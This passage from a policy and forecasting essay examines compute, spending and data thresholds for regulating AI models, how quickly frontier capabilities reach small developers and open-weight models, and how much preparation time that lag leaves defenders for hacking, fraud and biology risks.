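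Casper and colleagues would add a separate trigger based on spending. Expert-written text is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-written text costs less but uses a lot of compute, so a developer could stay under a single limit by choosing between them. A spending trigger would cover a company that spent heavily on expert examples and practice environments. But a $10 million limit would cover Arcee's $20 million project and not someone who copied DeepSeek's student model for a few thousand dollars.

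### Testing models, watching companies and controlling data

Capability tests measure the danger more directly than compute thresholds do. A test of exploit building or virology can detect an ability whether it came from compute, better training text or a teacher model, so it could catch R1's successors and specialised models that fall below every threshold. European law already allows this, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

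It is hard to know which models to test, and when. A developer can't test a model before training it, and if it publishes the weights before testing, a bad result comes too late to withhold them. Serious tests also need experts, since a model may fail only because the testers used it badly, and scores on written biology tests have been a poor guide to how much a model helps in a laboratory. The European Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first.

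Fully testing every small model would burden harmless developers far more than the safety benefit would justify. Under a less expensive system, anyone releasing a capable open-weight model would run a few standard automated tests, and only models with high scores would go on to expert trials. The automated tests would take most developers a few hours of chip time, though someone would have to write good questions and keep them from leaking. The system would also depend on developers being honest, since a criminal group that trained a model in secret wouldn't submit it.

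Governments could also regulate companies instead of models, which Epoch AI suggests as a way to avoid arguing over which compute belongs to which model. A company-wide rule could cover a developer's teacher and student models, tools and internal uses, with almost no burden on hobbyists. The state laws partly do this with their $500 million revenue threshold. Such rules work well for the first appearance of a new frontier ability, because few companies can produce one. They would miss a start-up or university that released a dangerous specialised model, and they can't be enforced against a company that refuses to deal with the country making them.

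Compute thresholds still matter for controlling the spread of dangerous models, because most people who misuse a model will have got it from a company. DWT notes that businesses that only use, host or build on others' models aren't frontier developers under the New York law. Any duty to check a model before release therefore has to fall on whoever trained it. The EU places this duty on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, and an open-source licence doesn't exempt them from the transparency rules. Below that threshold, the developer of an open-weight model has no duty to assess catastrophic risks unless the Commission designates the model.

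A trigger could also depend on the data used to train a model. The revoked order's biological threshold did this in a simple way by combining the type of data with a low compute threshold. A stricter version would ignore compute and require anyone training a model on any of a short list of dangerous datasets, such as unpublished measurements of what makes a pathogen worse, to notify a regulator or work in a secure system. This would cover even a small group using one of those datasets on an ordinary computer. It would also burden scientists who need the same data, so the list would have to stay short.

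Triggers based on training data would work much less well for hacking. When Moonshot left security material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's extra training, the model still kept most of its improvement at building exploits. A rule that covered the programming data behind that improvement would cover nearly every coding assistant. For fraud and persuasion, the relevant data is ordinary conversation, so no sensible trigger exists.

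### Could efficiency gains end compute-based restraint?

Developers that cross current thresholds mostly have to disclose information and test their models. Barnett considers a much stronger use of thresholds, in which governments agree to ban training above a certain amount of compute. Under that plan, governments would move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and inspect one another's compliance.

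As training became more efficient, governments would have to keep lowering the compute limit, until developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett thinks restraint would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough. He considers this loss almost impossible to reverse because people can't unlearn a better method.

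An H100 running for a year at 40% of its peak performs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. For a model that now takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to be trained on that one chip in a year, the compute required would have to fall by a factor of 40,000. That would take almost ten years if it fell threefold a year, or about two and a half if it fell sixtyfold, the two ends of Barnett's range. Even the slower date may be too early, because some improvements help only large training runs, and small models have trouble storing obscure facts. But a ban would become hard to enforce well before then, since hiding a few hundred chips is much easier than hiding a hundred thousand.

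Barnett therefore expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold back progress for more than a few months. An earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), suggests that merely limiting researchers' compute wouldn't achieve much. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute the original experiments took. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, little more than one H100 can do in a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount.

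About half the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total operations set at GPT-2's training compute. Researchers would also have adapted by running smaller experiments, so the effect of a cap might have been even weaker. However, the study counts only the published experiments behind successful ideas. It leaves out failures and later checks that an idea holds up in a large run, which is where companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu seem to spend much of their compute. The compute used per innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need around 10^24 FLOP and a thousand H100s, and a cap could start to matter.

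The study contains little about data, but the compute used to make recent datasets suggests that a cap would affect some kinds of data much more than others. Eight H100s could score and filter 15 trillion tokens of web text for an educational corpus like FineWeb-Edu in about a month, but they would need about 14 years to generate the synthetic text for Trinity.

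## How should forecasts of spreading capabilities treat data?

Forecasters should count better training data as part of software progress when anyone can get the data, and as a separate requirement when few people can. At published rates of software progress, a small developer would have to wait one to ten years before it could train a model with an ability that first appeared at 10^26 FLOP. Open-weight models have recently matched the general capability scores of publicly released closed models within about two to ten months, depending on the test. For most kinds of misuse, the next open-weight release is therefore a better guide to when an ability will spread than the falling cost of training.

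### Why leaders find new abilities first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple framework for what happens as training gets cheaper. It has two steps:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, b is the number of operations that money buys, and p is the performance of the resulting model, such as its loss on test text. The function f_h depends on the price of chips, and f_a on training methods. Together they give

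p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips and methods both improve, so the same spending buys more performance next year than this year:

f_c(i) at time t+1 > f_c(i) at time t

This improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

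Suppose an ability needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and the requirement falls threefold a year. A frontier company with 10^26 FLOP reaches the ability after one year, a company with 10^25 after about three, and a small developer with 10^24 after about five. By then, the frontier company's 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to 3 × 10^28 FLOP with the original methods, and the company has had four years to discover new abilities.

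The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities, so Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to encounter most of them first. These developers may not notice the abilities at once, since some are discovered only after release. Specialised models are an exception because they can require far less compute. AlphaFold, the protein model, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

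The equations assume that developers have enough data. Better public text improves f_a for everyone who downloads it, but a private dataset improves it only for the owner. If an ability depends on private data, a small developer may wait indefinitely for it, however cheap compute becomes.

### When followers catch up

Smaller developers catch up with the leaders when more performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more compute now gains almost nothing on that task. A voice assistant that needs to recognise only twenty commands gains nothing from learning rare words. In such cases the access effect continues while the performance effect fades.

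Persuasive writing may be close to such a ceiling, because larger models have brought diminishing returns in tests of political messages. Hacking doesn't look close to one, and it also puts attackers and defenders in direct competition. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small advantage can be worth a lot in a contest, as it is in stock trading or a court case.

Once several models score nearly 100% on a benchmark, the measured lag between them shrinks towards zero, even if the best model is much better at harder work. A forecaster who relies on an old, easy test will then mistakenly conclude that followers have caught up.

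### How long would a small developer need?

Suppose an ability first appears at 10^26 FLOP and a small developer can use 10^24. The requirement has to fall by a factor G of 100. If software progress cuts the requirement by a factor of r each year, the wait in years is

t = ln(G) / ln(r)

The lowest rate in the table comes from Patel and Han's small-scale experiment on public corpora and training recipes (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026).

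| Software progress per year | Basis for the rate | Years for a 100-fold fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han, small pretraining runs | 10.2 |
| 3 times | Close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012–2023 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 2.0 |
| 50 times | Top of Epoch AI's 80% interval | 1.2 |

The forecast date depends far more on the rate of progress than on the exact starting point. At threefold progress a year, halving G to 50 brings the date forward by less than eight months, whereas raising the rate to tenfold brings it forward by more than two years.

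A threefold rate seems a reasonable central case for a small developer. The rate of 1.57 excludes synthetic data and post-training, while the tenfold rate may include gains that appear only in training runs larger than a small developer can afford.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can shorten the wait further. If it cuts the compute requirement fivefold, G falls from 100 to 20, and at threefold annual progress the wait falls from 4.2 years to 2.7. This reduction depends on having a suitable stronger model, and a forecast should apply it only once, not every year.

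A forecast can easily count the same saving twice. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate draws partly on studies that include distilled models, so the rate already includes some of the benefit of distillation. Dividing G by five for distillation as well would make the forecast date too early. The Patel and Han rate comes from public corpora without synthetic data, so adding distillation to it does not double-count the saving, and doing so cuts the wait from 10.2 years to 6.6.

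Cheaper chips could also shorten the wait. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling in computing power per dollar about every two years, or 1.41 times a year. Combined with threefold software progress, that would cut the wait to 3.2 years for a developer whose budget stays fixed in dollars. But the price of year-long H100 contracts rose between October 2025 and March 2026, so forecasters can't assume this gain every year.

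If the frontier keeps using more compute, small developers will wait longer for abilities that appear later. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Suppose that continues while a small developer stays at 10^24 FLOP. An ability that first appears next year, at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, then needs 400 times the developer's compute, and at threefold yearly progress the wait is 5.5 years. For each year later that an ability first appears, the wait grows by about 15 months. Older abilities still reach the small developer, but it falls further behind the newest ones.

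### How far behind are open-weight models?

People who download a model don't have to wait for any of this. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, using different tests and different definitions of matching.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates, most based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that models can complete half the time. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day an open model's weights were released to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index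 from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Measurement | Test | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
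| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 175 days at release |

The difference between the lags on public and private benchmarks deserves the most attention. Developers can train on public questions or very similar material, so a short lag on public benchmarks may partly reflect practice for the test. Forecasts of real help with an unfamiliar task should lean towards the longer lag on private benchmarks.

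The lag also moves up and down with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93. A figure taken on release day therefore understates the typical lag.

Even estimates of how far open-source AI lagged in the past depend on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at nearly ten months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, the widest it found. The comparison of 17 benchmarks finds the smallest gap around DeepSeek's release of R1, one month later. Unlike V3, R1 could reason at length before answering, so the choice of model and benchmark determines whether the gap that winter looks large or small. A trend based on a few releases is therefore weak evidence that the lag is shrinking or growing.

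A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much the models differ in ability. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a four-month lag now represents nearly twice the difference in ability that it did in those two years. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

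### Does the framework fit these lags?

A leading open-weight company has roughly a tenth of a frontier company's compute. If it relied only on software progress to catch up, it would trail by two years if software improved threefold a year and by one year if it improved tenfold, but the measured lags are much shorter.

In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released 173 days earlier, scored 150. The error ranges overlap, so the models were about equal. Kimi's training took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. By these estimates, Kimi used about an eleventh of the compute.

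If software progress explained all of that, it would have to run at about 170-fold a year, far above any published estimate. If distillation gave a one-off fivefold saving, software progress would only have to explain the remaining factor of 2.3 over 173 days. That is about sixfold a year, which is within the published range. This doesn't prove that distillation accounts for the fivefold difference, since better engineering, copied ideas or an error in the guess about GPT-5 could also explain it.

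Comparing only one pair of models can also mislead forecasters. By a speculative estimate, xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, but it scored slightly lower. A forecaster who had picked Grok 4 as the frontier model would have concluded that compute hardly matters.

The framework assumes that developers invest a constant amount, have equal access to better methods and can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions later in the paper. The last is the most misleading for misuse, because a small developer who needs an ability can choose whichever route is ready first:

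T_train = the later of T_compute and T_data

T = the earlier of T_train and (T_release + T_adapt)

T_compute is the date when the developer can afford the training run, and T_data is the date when the developer can get the necessary data. T_release is the date when somebody publishes a strong enough open-weight model, and T_adapt is the time needed to modify it. In the central case, T_compute is about four years away, or under three with distillation, while T_release may be less than one year away. Slightly better training data in that case changes T_compute but not T.

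A lack of essential data can hold up both routes, which a forecast that folds all data into a single yearly rate can't show.

### Why falling prices don't measure training compute

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

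How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how long models have had the ability. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games. They fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors arrive.

These are the costs of running models. They can fall while training compute stays the same, because developers now train smaller models on more text. Epoch AI finds that training text per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Better chips and smaller profit margins also lower prices. In a comment on the essay, Nils Lehr adds that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss.

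Using 13 for r in the formula would be a mistake, because the price customers pay to use a model is weak evidence of who can afford to train it. It would shorten the wait for a 100-fold fall to 1.8 years, less than half the central estimate.

Price helps to forecast the scale of misuse. One attempt at the British institute's simulated network attack cost $85 with a leading closed model. If prices for hacking fell 13-fold in a year, the same attempt would then cost about $6.50, and an attacker could try 13 times as many targets on the same budget. Forecasters therefore need all three measures: training compute to predict who can build a model, lag to predict when others can download an equally capable one, and price to predict how much anyone can use it.

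### What could make the lag longer?

Companies don't release all their models. Raschka notes that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he compares before their public models did. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI has published results for an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2. If a company holds a model back for three months, open-weight developers are three months further behind the true frontier than the public scores suggest, and they can't distil from the model during that time because they can't query it.

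Private data could widen the gap further. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. An open-weight developer does not receive that feedback when users run the model on their own machines. Closed companies can also show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning. A student model trained on those outputs then gets the answers without most of the reasoning, which was the most useful part of the R1 examples.

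Secrecy about methods has the same effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals don't already know much of that evidence.

The growing use of compute at the frontier is another reason. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster in 2026. The company published the losses of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

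That doesn't mean software progress became seven times faster, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute, and the published losses don't separate this from the effect of better data or methods. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a plausible explanation in which much of the change is temporary. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of research at once and caught up on compute. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that the losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

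Loss also doesn't measure the effects of anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Forecasters should use the OpenAI results to widen the range of possible lags, not to set a new value for r.

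### What could make it shorter?

Public datasets help small developers most directly, because they move T_data to today. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the Allen Institute's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Marin project among the models released with both training data and code. Nvidia publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models. The companies with the strongest open-weight models disclose less about their data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Without that recipe, outsiders can use the models but can't reproduce their training.

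AI systems could also take over data research, such as writing filters, generating exercises and testing which data mixture trains a small model best. Much of this work needs only modest compute, so it may suit a small developer better than research on huge training runs. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) interprets METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research there. The company with the best models and the most chips will probably gain more from such labour than its followers, as Pilz and colleagues anticipated. But if the resulting datasets become public, small developers will reach a given level of capability sooner than they otherwise would.

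Released weights shorten the wait more than either, and their release depends on a few companies and governments. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and that a major US laboratory resumed releasing them around then. If strong releases stopped, T_release would be much later, and the estimates of one to ten years for training from scratch would start to matter. Earlier models would remain available, so a ban would delay only abilities that hadn't yet spread.

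### What is the lag for?

Pilz and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit harm depends on how much time defenders have to prepare between a leading company's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. Governments can use that time only if they hear about the discovery, so Pilz and colleagues would require the largest developers to test thoroughly and share information.

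The useful time is usually shorter than the measured lag:

preparation time = date attackers can use the ability − date defenders learn of it

Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one four months after the closed model's release. If testers need one month to recognise the danger and software makers need two more to write fixes, customers have one month to install them. Keeping the closed model private for three months before release could add three months to the total, but only if the company told defenders at the start. Anthropic did something like this when it gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview.

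Publishing a security fix can create a new deadline, because the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had used fixes in Firefox's public source code to build working attacks before the updates reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For this kind of attack, the time that matters is the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, so a general lag of four months offers no protection.

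Defenders can also use the leaders' stronger models, for example to find flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This works only where defenders can develop a defence in time. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one. A few months may be enough to repair a browser, but it is far too little time to develop a treatment.

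### Why one lag can't serve for every danger

For fraud, the delay before frontier capabilities spread gives defenders almost no useful time, because anyone can already download models that write convincing messages. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched earlier frontier performance within a year. Forecasts of fraud should therefore consider how quickly the price of using models is falling and how easily criminals can reach victims.

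AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, somewhat longer than the general lag. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time. The hacking lag is an average, and it differs between finding a flaw, building an exploit and running a long attack, so a forecast needs a separate date for each.

Forecasters should make at least two forecasts for biology, one for models that give general advice and one for specialised models of DNA and proteins. For general advice, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology as well as hacking. But written tests have been a poor guide to laboratory success, and a developer who filters the training text can keep facts out of a model that otherwise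 scores well. For specialised models, compute is already affordable, and the date when dangerous capabilities spread depends on who can get the right sequences and measurements.

| Danger | What mostly sets the date | Measured lag of open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and persuasion | Price, and access to victims | Little or none for basic tasks |
| Hacking | Strong open releases and practice on long tasks | 4–7 months |
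| Biology: general advice | Open releases, unfiltered text, laboratory skill | A few months on tests, unknown in laboratories |
| Biology: specialised models | Access to sensitive data | Not a useful measure |

### A checklist for forecasters

- Name one ability and a test that would show it, preferably with private questions or a trial with real users. "Dangerous AI" is too broad to date.
- Say whether the person will train a model, adapt one or download one, and estimate each route separately. The earliest date is the one that matters.
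- Record when the ability first appeared and how much compute that model used. Savings made before then are already in the figure.
- Choose a rate of software progress measured near the small developer's scale, and give a range. A single rate hides most of the uncertainty.
- Count each one-off saving, such as distillation, only once, and check whether the chosen rate already includes it.
- Ask whether the necessary data is public, for sale or private. If it is private, give it its own date instead of assuming that cheaper compute will replace it.
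- Keep chip prices, the price of running models and training compute apart.
- Subtract the time needed to discover the danger, tell defenders and put a defence in place.
- State which events would change the forecast, such as the end of open releases, the publication of a sensitive dataset or a new way to distil from closed models.
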